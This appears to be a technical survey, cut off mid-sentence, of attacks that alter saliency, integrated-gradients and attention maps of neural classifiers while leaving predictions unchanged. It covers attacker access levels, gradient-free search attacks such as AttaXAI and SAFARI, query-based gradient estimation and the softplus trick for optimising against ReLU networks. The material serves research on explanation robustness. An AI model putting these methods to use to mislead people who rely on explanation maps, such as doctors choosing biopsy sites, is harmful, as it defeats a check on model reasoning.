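# What an attacker needs to know to change an AI model's explanation: model-specific and model-agnostic attacks on gradient, integrated-gradients and attention maps

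## Explanation maps and what counts as an attack on one

An explanation map gives each part of an AI model's input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the model's prediction. In an image, the parts are pixels or small square patches, and the map, commonly called a saliency map, is usually drawn as a heatmap over the picture. In a text, the parts are words or pieces of words. Doctors, factory engineers and others who have to act on a model's output use these maps to check whether a prediction rests on sensible evidence.

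Researchers have known since 2017 that many of these maps can change greatly when the input changes too little for a viewer to notice and the prediction stays the same. An attacker could exploit this instability, and what they must know about the model to find such an input change depends partly on how the map is calculated.

### Scores and gradients

Most of the models in this field are classifiers: they take an input and pick one class from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant". The input $x$ is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, one for each pixel and colour channel. From these the network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

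$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

The derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score for class $c$ changes as the input value $x_i$ increases slightly and everything else is held fixed. The gradient $\nabla S_c(x)$ is the list of all these derivatives. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass but requires the network's weights.

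### The simple gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought gradient maps to deep image classifiers. Their reasoning starts from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. There the size of each weight shows directly how much the matching pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So they took the size of the gradient at each pixel as the pixel's importance. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and they kept the largest:

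$$h_p(x) = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{p,\text{colour}}} \right|$$

They used the score $S_c$ rather than the probability $P_c$, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. Later, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, divided each map by its total so that the pixel scores add up to one, which means that doubling every pixel's score doesn't count as a change.

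The simple gradient map shows only how tiny changes to this exact input would affect the output, though most viewers take it to show more. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map gives $x$ no credit, even though only $x$ could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

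### Integrated gradients

Their remedy was integrated gradients. The user picks a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image, or for text an all-zero embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model). The method then averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$h_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

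Here $F$ is the model's output for the class in question. In the one-input example, with $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by 2, the change in the input, gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores in an integrated-gradients map add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

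Computers replace the integral with a sum over $M$ evenly spaced points:

$$h_i(x) \approx \frac{x_i - x'_i}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{M}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5% of the true value, though a strongly non-linear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness means the scores should add up to the difference in output, so if their sum is not close to that difference, $M$ is too small.

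The choice of reference input can change the result considerably. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Each feature scores one half when measured from (0, 0), but from (1, 0) the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second feature changes between the two inputs. Both maps are correct for their reference inputs, and they differ even though there was no attack. A before-and-after test of an attack therefore has to hold the reference input fixed. Studies also use different reference inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues, for example, measured from an average image instead of a black one, with $M = 100$.

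### Attention maps

Transformers provide another source of scores. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of network for translation. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. A token is a word or word piece in a text, or a patch of the image in a vision transformer. Many transformer classifiers add a class token and make the final prediction from that token's state after the last layer.

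In each layer the network computes three vectors from every token's current state: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices, these are $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The layer compares every query with every key and turns the results into weights,

$$W = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

and its output is $WV$. Row $i$ of $W$ holds the shares in which token $i$ draws on the values of all the tokens, and each row adds up to one. The number $d$ is the length of a key vector. Dividing by its square root stops the products from growing so large that the softmax puts almost all the weight on one token. A layer runs several such computations side by side, called heads, each with its own weights.

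The easiest attention map to make is the class token's row of $W$ in the last layer, averaged over the heads. It is a poor map in many networks, because by the upper layers every token's state contains a mixture of all the others. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested this on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

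Attention rollout is their attempt to trace the mixing back to the input. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so a token also carries its own state forward. To represent this, rollout mixes each layer's head-averaged weights half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It then multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

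The class token's row of $R$ is the map. Suppose there are two tokens, the class token and one word, with the same attention weights in both layers. The class token's weights are 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the word, and the word's are 0.6 on the class token and 0.4 on itself. After mixing in the identity, the class token's row is (0.6, 0.4) and the word's row is (0.3, 0.7). Multiplying the two layers gives the class token a row of (0.48, 0.52), so the word's score is 0.52, compared with a raw weight of 0.8.

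On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. But when Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with input gradients on a second model, a small language model trained to judge sentiment, the correlations were near zero, at 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, point out that rollout uses the real attention matrices but averages heads and multiplies layers, a calculation the model never performs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accepts the same limit and uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes.

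Rollout's formula contains no class score, so the map is the same whichever class the user asks about. Computing it requires the attention weights of every layer but no gradients. Rollout is also not defined for every transformer. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) benchmarked attribution methods on eight image models, seven of them transformers or transformer hybrids. They could define rollout for only one, the original design with a class token and attention across the whole image.

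### Five other methods

Studies of attacks also test these methods:

- Grad-CAM, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), weights the feature maps of a network's final convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them up into a coarse heatmap.
- LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the class score back through the network layer by layer and keeps the total constant as it divides it up.
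- DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it divides up the difference between the output for the input and the output for a reference input.
- LIME hides random regions of the input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them.
- SHAP scores a feature by the average change in output when that feature joins the others, over every order in which the features could join (its Shapley value), and in practice it estimates this average.

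LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP need only the model's outputs, while Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT need its internals.

### The three conditions of an attack

Here $\delta$ is the change an attacker makes to the input, $g$ is the model's full set of outputs and $h$ is the explanation map. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions for a manipulated image, and the 2017 work on fragility has nearly the same three.

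1. The input looks the same: $\delta$ is small.
2. The prediction stays the same: $g(x + \delta) \approx g(x)$.
3. The map changes: $h(x + \delta)$ is close to a map the attacker chose, or far from $h(x)$.

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce a chosen map or to concentrate the high scores in a chosen region. In an untargeted attack, any large change to the map counts as success.

Studies define the first two conditions differently. For "looks the same", they use a numerical limit on the change to the image as a proxy for human perception. Ghorbani and colleagues let no pixel value change by more than a fixed $\epsilon$, for example 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They formally require only that the winning class stay the same, although they report that the model's confidence hardly changed either. Dombrowski and colleagues require the probabilities of all the classes to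 stay roughly the same. An attack that meets this stricter requirement is more worrying in practice, because a drop in confidence from 99% to 55% might well make a careful user suspicious.

In the better-known adversarial example, the attacker also makes a small change to the input, but the aim is a wrong prediction. The picture still looks like a dog, but the model now outputs "cat". *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) defines both attacks in the same notation. An adversarial example requires $g(x + \delta) \neq g(x)$, while an attack on an explanation requires $g(x + \delta) \approx g(x)$ and different maps. A monitor that compares predictions with the right answers can therefore catch the adversarial example but not the attack on the map. The survey also covers attacks that alter the model or its training data and leave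 the explained input alone. The three conditions above do not apply to those attacks as they stand.

The usual example of harm is medical. Suppose a network correctly classifies a pathology image as malignant, but someone has altered the image so that its map highlights healthy tissue. Because the diagnosis is right, nothing prompts the doctor to check the image again. But if the doctor uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, as in the scenario of Ghorbani and colleagues, the sample comes from the wrong place. The scenario is hypothetical, but when Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, they expected retina specialists to consult the maps in deciding borderline grades.

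The gradient at $x + \delta$ is correct for that input, so Ghorbani and colleagues are careful not to call the altered map false. The attacker exploits the user's assumption that two images that look alike and get the same prediction must also get the same explanation. That assumption fails because the network's behaviour varies sharply between neighbouring inputs.

### Measuring how far a map has moved

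The third condition must also be quantified. Four measures recur, and three of them can be illustrated with a five-pixel map whose scores are (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) before an attack and (0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05) after it.

Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that are still among the top $k$ after the attack. With $k = 2$, the top pixels are the first and second before the attack and the third and second after it, so the intersection is 50%. Ghorbani and colleagues use $k = 1{,}000$ on large photographs. That is about 2% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top pixels by chance.

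Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete ordering. Rank the $n$ pixels in each map, let $r_i$ be the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks, and, if there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It is 1 for identical orderings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The five-pixel example gives 0.3.

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the two maps' scores, which is 0.031 in the example. Zero means the maps are identical, and there is no fixed maximum. The error depends on the scale of the maps, so results from two studies are comparable only if both scaled their maps in the same way. Dombrowski and colleagues make each map add up to one, so a typical pixel in a large image has a very small score, which makes the errors smaller too.

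SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes from the study of image quality. It slides a small window over both maps and compares the average, the spread and the joint variation of the scores inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ is a variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final SSIM is the average over all the windows, and it equals 1 for identical maps. Dombrowski and colleagues report SSIM along with mean squared error and the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. They treat both SSIM and the Pearson correlation as ranging from 0 to 1, although either can be negative.

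An untargeted attack succeeds when the maps before and after have little in common, and a targeted one succeeds when the new map closely resembles the target. Dombrowski and colleagues also apply the same measures to the two images, and treat high similarity as evidence for the first condition. Because ordinary noise also changes these maps, Ghorbani and colleagues shifted every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random and measured how much further their planned changes of the same size moved the map.

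## Which attacks are model-specific and which are model-agnostic

Baniecki and Biecek divide attacks on explanations into those that work only on neural networks and those that are model-agnostic, which work on any function from inputs to outputs, such as a neural network, a decision tree or a list of rules. Most of the attacks in their survey work only on neural networks, often because the attacker uses gradient descent on the input or the model's weights, which requires a model with usable gradients.

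The survey's table of attacks lists 25 works and marks 14 as specific to neural networks and 11 as model-agnostic. Two of the 11 use explanations to find out whether someone's record was in the training data, rather than manipulating the explanations. Most of the other 23 works alter the model or the data behind the explanation. Only nine change just the input being explained and leave the prediction unchanged, and six of those assume a neural network.

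The next table shows how many of the nine tested each explanation method. The counts are minimums because the survey shortens long lists of methods. For the model-agnostic attacks, the counts include methods that the survey omits but the original papers name.

| Explanation method | Attacks specific to neural networks (of 6) | Model-agnostic attacks (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 5 | 1 |
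| Integrated gradients | 4 | 2 |
| LRP | 3 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM and similar maps | 2 | 1 |
| LIME | none named | 2 |
| SHAP | none named | 1 |
| Attention maps | none named | 0 |

The information an explanation method requires doesn't determine whether an attack on it is model-specific or model-agnostic. Computing integrated gradients exactly requires the network's gradients, yet two model-agnostic attacks target this method. The survey lists an attack on SHAP as specific to neural networks because the attacker retrains the network, even though SHAP itself requires only the model's outputs.

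The survey's table includes attacks tested on transformers, but no attacks on attention maps. One attack on text classifiers used the transformers DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and an attack on concept-based explanations included a vision transformer, but neither tested attention as the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek name explanations of transformers as a subject for future work.

### Three attacks on gradient maps that use no gradients

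In the three model-agnostic attacks, the attacker finds input changes by trial and error. The attacker tries a change, looks at the resulting map and keeps the change if it altered the map as intended. For a gradient map, the explanation tool still computes gradients, but the attacker does not work with them directly.

Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, built a targeted attack of this kind called AttaXAI. In each round it draws random changes to the image from a normal distribution, submits the altered images and computes a loss for each:

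$$\alpha \,\lVert h(x+\delta) - h_{\text{target}} \rVert + \beta \,\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x) \rVert$$

The first term is the distance from the map to the attacker's target, and the second is the change in the model's outputs. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. The attack then shifts the centre of the distribution towards changes with a lower loss and draws new samples. Vitrack Tamam and her co-authors tested it on simple gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, guided backpropagation (a variant of backpropagation that discards negative gradients), LRP and DeepLIFT, but not on integrated gradients.

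*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) covers integrated gradients, along with Grad-CAM, LRP, DeepLIFT, LIME, SHAP and two others. It uses a genetic algorithm that starts with a population of slightly altered images and scores each by how far its map has moved from the original. An image that changes the prediction gets a negative score, so it is unlikely to survive. The algorithm then swaps half the values between pairs of surviving images, changes a few values at random, and repeats the cycle. The search for the largest change in the map is untargeted.

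*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on explanations of text models that replaces words with near-synonyms. The attack first deletes each word in turn to see how much the prediction depends on it. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 replacements and recomputes the explanation for each resulting sentence whose predicted label stays the same. It keeps the replacement that changes the explanation most, then moves to the next word. The same procedure is used against both LIME and integrated gradients. LIME requires only the model's outputs, so the attacker can run it without help. For integrated gradients, the attacker needs either the weights or someone else to supply the map.

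All three groups tested their attacks only on neural networks. "Model-agnostic" therefore describes how the search works, and the experiments don't show that it succeeds on other kinds of model. A decision tree, for example, has no useful gradient map to attack, because its output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Success can also vary between explanation methods. *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* reports that existing black-box attacks that alter individual pixels struggle against coarser maps such as Grad-CAM.

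### Four questions behind one label

Papers describe attacks as "white-box", "black-box" or "grey-box", but the words answer different questions in different papers. Four questions need separate answers:

1. What does the explanation method need from the model?
2. What does the attack procedure assume about the model?
3. What can the attacker see?
4. What can the attacker change?

Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") uses "white-box" and "black-box" to describe the explanation method, not the attacker's access. A white-box method takes the model's parameters as an input, and a black-box method uses only the model's input-output behaviour. The paper's table of attacks classifies each one by the explanation method it targets. It therefore correctly lists AttaXAI as white-box, because AttaXAI attacks gradient maps, while the paper that introduced AttaXAI also correctly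 calls it black-box, because the attacker sees no gradients.

The survey's split between neural networks and any predictive function concerns the second question and doesn't settle the third. An attacker might have a neural network's weights and still search by trial and error, or might know only that the hidden model is a neural network and prepare an attack using a different network.

Besides the model, Noppel and Wressnegger count the original inputs, the choice of explanation method and its parameters as things an attacker may know. For integrated gradients, the parameters include the reference input and the number of steps. If a hospital's software uses a blurred reference image and the attacker computes the map with a black one, the attacker may change a different map from the one a doctor sees.

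Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish attackers who can change the input, the model or the whole system that produces predictions and explanations. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, lists the training data as a separate, fourth category. Control over the input also varies. One attacker may alter every pixel slightly, another may control only a small patch, such as a sticker on an object, and a third may have to find a single change that works on many images. A result for the first attacker is weak evidence about the other two. An attacker who can read a model's weights can't necessarily change them. For example, anyone can download a public model, but that doesn't let them alter the copy a hospital runs.

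An attack from cybersecurity shows how far the labels can drift. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, describe a black-box attack on gradient-based explanations and report success on three security datasets, both at misleading the explanation alone and at misleading it together with the classifier. Later papers classify the same attack in these ways:

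- Vitrack Tamam and colleagues keep the label "black-box".
- Baniecki and Biecek mark it as specific to neural networks.
- Noppel and Wressnegger list it under white-box explanation methods.
- Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, call it a grey-box attack on LIME and SHAP.

The first three descriptions can all be true, since an attacker can target a gradient-based explanation of a neural network without having the network's weights. The last description contradicts Kuppa and Le-Khac's own account, in which the attack targets gradient-based methods. A reader who knew the attack from only one of these descriptions could easily misjudge what it requires.

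Babadi and Karimipour's own attack, X-Shift, has a similar problem. It targets heatmaps from CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They write in the introduction that the attack needs no access to the model's parameters or architecture. But their section on the attacker's abilities includes access to gradient information, and each step of the algorithm moves the image along the sign of a gradient. They justify this on the grounds that CLIP's weights are public. They seem to use "grey-box" to mean that the attacker doesn't know the training data and doesn't change the weights. X-Shift is a full-access attack in terms of what the attacker can see, so its results are not evidence about a service that hides its weights and returns only scores.

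### Levels of access

Even when "black-box" means that the weights are hidden, the term covers very different levels of access. In another survey titled *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies that use explanations to copy models or extract private data. They found the term applied both to services that return only a class label and to services that return the full gradient for every input. For a linear model, one gradient reveals all the weights. In an experiment they cite, copying a small image classifier to 95% accuracy took 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned labels.

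These studies concern theft and privacy, but access varies in the same way for an attacker who wants to change a map. The next table lists five levels.

| What the attacker has | What it makes possible | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (full access) | Exact calculation of any map and, where the map is differentiable, of how each input value would change it | Possibly the settings of the explanation method |
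| A substitute model | The same calculations on the substitute, in the hope that the result carries over to the real model | Any guarantee that it does |
| Scores and maps from queries | Trial-and-error search against whatever map the service returns, including an attention map | The weights, and usually the exact gradients |
| Scores only from queries | Running LIME or SHAP privately, and estimating gradient and integrated-gradients maps | Any direct view of attention |
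| No queries | Random changes, or changes prepared on a substitute | Feedback on the map and on whether the prediction stayed the same |

AttaXAI and the genetic algorithm in *SAFARI* need the model's scores and explanation maps. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues argue that this access is realistic because deployed systems already return explanations with their predictions. That may be true of some products, but it has to be checked for each one, because a system that shows a heatmap to a radiologist may not show it to whoever supplies the image.

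An attacker can also combine levels of access or move between them. An attacker who can see the model's scores can train a substitute to imitate it, and returned maps can make this easier, as the gradient queries did in the theft experiment. But a picture of a simple gradient map reveals less than the gradient itself, because it omits the signs and keeps only the largest derivative at each pixel.

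An attacker can sometimes obtain explanation maps even when a service does not return them. Oksuz and colleagues call an explanation "attacker-derived" when the attacker works it out from predictions or builds it with a substitute model. They describe privacy attacks that used such explanations to keep part of their advantage against services that returned none. Whether an attacker can also use this approach to change a map depends on the type of map.

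### What the outputs reveal about each map

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if they are built differently. An explanation method satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives two such networks the same map. The researchers treat this as a requirement for a good method because training can produce either of two sets of weights that represent the same function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which one it produces.

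Simple gradients meet the requirement because a derivative depends only on the function, not on the intermediate steps the network uses to compute it. For example, doubling the weights into a hidden ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's output the same for every input. The gradient also stays the same, since backpropagation multiplies the doubled weights by the halved one. Integrated gradients average such derivatives along a line, so they meet the requirement too.

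For an attacker, this means that the model's outputs contain everything needed to work out the map. To estimate one derivative, the attacker raises one input value slightly, lowers it by the same amount and compares the two outputs:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{F(x + t e_i) - F(x - t e_i)}{2t}$$

Here $t$ is a small number and $e_i$ changes only input value $i$. For a colour image with 150,528 values, this takes 301,056 queries.

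Random changes to all the values at once can produce a rougher estimate with fewer queries. If the attacker adds normally distributed noise $\epsilon_k$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input $n$ times, the estimate is

$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^{n} F(x + \epsilon_k)\,\epsilon_k$$

The sum weights each noise pattern by the output it produced, so patterns that raise the output contribute most. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) introduces GEEX, which uses this weighting to approximate integrated gradients. For each query, GEEX picks a random point on the line from the reference input to the real input and adds noise there. It then combines the results. Cai and Wunder prove that, with enough samples, GEEX satisfies completeness and implementation invariance.

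Cai and Wunder built GEEX to explain models and did not use it in an attack. They tested it by removing pixels in the order of their scores and measuring the average fractional drop in the model's confidence. With 5,000 queries per image, GEEX scored 0.947 on small pictures of handwritten digits, against 0.943 for true integrated gradients. On ImageNet photographs it scored 0.795 against 0.881, and the gap narrowed as they added queries. This is good evidence that someone without the weights can produce a useful map, but weaker evidence that the map matches the true one pixel by pixel, because the removal test doesn't measure that.

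The noise formula estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the model, averaged over inputs near $x$. If the noise is wide, this averaging smooths out the sharp local variation that lets small input changes alter a simple gradient map. Narrow noise avoids this, but the outputs then differ only slightly, and a service that rounds its scores could hide the differences. The attacker also has to estimate a new map for every change they try, which multiplies the number of queries.

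What an attacker can learn also depends on which output the service returns. Adding the same amount to every class score never changes the probabilities, even if the amount varies from image to image, so scores of 102 and 100 give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and 0. Two networks can therefore return identical probabilities but have different gradients for the class score $S_c$, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used for their maps. Someone who sees only probabilities can estimate the gradient of a probability, or of the difference between two class scores, but can't determine the gradient of one score. Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients for an output between 0 and 1, so probabilities are enough for that version. A service that returns only the winning class reveals much less, because a small change to the input usually doesn't change the label.

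A model's outputs determine some of the other maps but not all. LIME and general-purpose SHAP use only the outputs, so functionally equivalent models get the same maps apart from differences due to random sampling. LRP and DeepLIFT can give different maps for functionally equivalent models. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute this to the two methods' use of finite differences instead of derivatives, since the chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences. Grad-CAM uses feature maps from inside the network, so its maps may also differ between models with the same outputs.

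Sundararajan and colleagues do not discuss attention, but a small example shows that attention maps also fail their requirement. A head's output is $WV$, its attention weights multiplied by its value vectors. If the weights that compute one head's values are all zero, that head contributes nothing to the prediction, whatever its attention weights are. Two transformers that differ only in that head's queries and keys therefore give the same output for every input, but their attention maps differ. For example, if a layer has two heads and the working one gives a certain word a weight of 0.5, the other might give it 0.8 in the first network and 0.2 in the second. Averaged over the heads, the word's weight is 0.65 in the first network and 0.35 in the second, and attention rollout starts from these averages.

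A trained transformer is unlikely to contain a head that is idle in this strict sense, but the example shows that an attacker cannot determine a hidden transformer's attention map from scores alone, however many queries they make. To target a particular attention map, an attacker needs the weights, a service that returns the map, or a substitute model whose attention behaves the same way. Many deployed transformers are public models with only light further training, which may make a good substitute easier to find. An attacker with only scores might also shift the attention map by accident while changing something else, but could not see that it had moved.

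## Why a small input change can move a gradient map

Two input values are enough to show the effect. Take a model whose output is the larger of its two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The form on the right is a tiny neural network with one ReLU unit. At the input (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and only $x_1$ affects it, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input value by 0.01 has reversed the gradient map without changing the prediction.

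The reversal happens at a kink, the line $x_1 = x_2$ where the ReLU unit switches on or off. Any network built from ReLUs and weighted sums consists of linear pieces joined at such kinks. The output is continuous across a kink, but the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces, so a small input change can alter the gradient map while barely changing the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly describe deep networks as having many transitions between nearly linear regions, and they expect inputs close to a transition to be the most fragile. In a large network, one unit contributes only a little to the gradient, so an attacker usually has to push the input across many kinks at once.

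### Integrated gradients depend on where the path runs

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a line, which ought to dilute a jump at any one kink. How much it does so depends on the line. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) works out the change in output along a straight line through a piecewise-linear function, and finds that each piece's gradient counts in proportion to how much of the line lies inside it. The same reasoning gives the integrated-gradients score:

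$$h_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \sum_m \ell_m\, a_{m,i}$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the share of the line inside piece $m$, and $a_{m,i}$ is the derivative for input value $i$ in that piece. For the max model the maps are:

| Map | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0.5) | (0.02, 0.48) | (0, 0.50) |
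| Integrated gradients from (0.5, 0) | (0.50, 0) | (0.48, 0.02) |

The averaging gives no protection when the path starts at (0, 0). The line to (1.00, 0.99) runs just beside the kink for its whole length, and the small input change moves the whole line to the other side. When the path starts at (0, 0.5), the line to (1.00, 0.99) begins well inside the region where $x_2$ is larger and crosses the kink only after 98% of its length. The line to (0.99, 1.00) never crosses it. The two lines are therefore on different pieces only for the last 2% of the path, so the map barely changes.

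The resistance of integrated gradients to a small input change therefore depends on where the path crosses kinks and how much of the path the change can move across them. A stable map is not necessarily a good one, since the references (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) both give stable maps but credit opposite features.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove the unfavourable case with a similar function, $|x_1 - x_2|$, with (0, 0) as the baseline. Two inputs on either side of the kink can be arbitrarily close and have the same output, yet their scores for $x_1$ differ by 2, so no limit on the size of the input change can rule out such a jump. Real paths cross many kinks at scattered points, so the averaging usually helps somewhat, and Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest to attack of the three methods they tested.

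### The zero second derivative

An attacker who has the model's weights would want to use gradient descent to find the right input change, which requires the derivative of the map with respect to the input. A gradient map is already a derivative, so the attacker needs a second derivative. ReLU makes this difficult because its slope is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined.

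Suppose the attacker starts at (1.00, 0.99) and wants the map (0, 1). The squared distance between the current map and the target is 2, and it stays 2 for any small enough change to the input. The gradient of this distance is therefore zero, so an optimiser that follows it doesn't move, although an input with the desired map lies 0.01 away in each coordinate. The zero gradient doesn't show that the map is safe, because the local slope carries no information about where the next kink is.

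Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues get round this in the same way. While searching, they replace every ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

$\beta$ sets how sharply the function bends, and large values bring it close to ReLU. Its slope, $\sigma(\beta z) = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, rises gradually from 0 to 1. In the example with $\beta = 100$, the gradient for $x_1$ is 0.731 at (1.00, 0.99) and 0.269 at (0.99, 1.00). The second derivative, $\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)(1 - \sigma(\beta z))$, is 19.7 at the starting point, which lets the optimiser calculate that lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ moves the map towards the target. The attacker then puts the ReLUs back and tests the altered input on the real network, where in this case the map flips completely.

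The choice of $\beta$ is a compromise. At $\beta = 1$, the gradient for $x_1$ only falls from 0.5025 to 0.4975, and the smoothed model approximates the real one poorly, with an output of 1.69 instead of 1.00. At $\beta = 1{,}000$, the approximation is excellent, but almost all the bending happens right at the kink, and the second derivative at the starting point drops to 0.05. Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search, which gave slightly better results. For one architecture, DenseNet-121, they had to raise it from 30 to 300 because at lower values the smoothed network's maps did not resemble the originals.

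With integrated gradients, ReLU hides most, but not all, of the gradient an attacker could follow to change the score. With a baseline of (0, 0.5), the score of $x_1$ at (1.00, 0.99) grows at a rate of 1.94 as $x_1$ increases, mostly because the path crosses the kink earlier. Backpropagation through the averaged gradients returns 0.02 because it ignores the movement of the crossing point.

This problem is specific to ReLU. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) notes that smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU are now the norm. Both already have useful second derivatives, so an attacker can skip the substitution on networks that use them.

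Myana and colleagues found little evidence that smooth networks have steadier maps. They made 50 random changes to each of 100 photographs and recorded the largest ratio of proportional change in the map to proportional change in the image. For integrated gradients, the ratio was 30 on ResNet101, a ReLU network, and 19, 21, 42 and 134 on four networks with smooth activation functions. Because the changes were random and the prediction was allowed to change, these figures describe general instability, not the success of an attack. They suggest that the gradients of a deep network can vary sharply even when no single unit has a kink.

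### Second derivatives and the number of input values

Ghorbani and colleagues offer a general account of why planned changes work so well. It uses the Hessian $H$, the table of all second derivatives of the class score $S$. Entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the derivative for input value $i$ changes as input value $j$ increases. For a small input change $\delta$,

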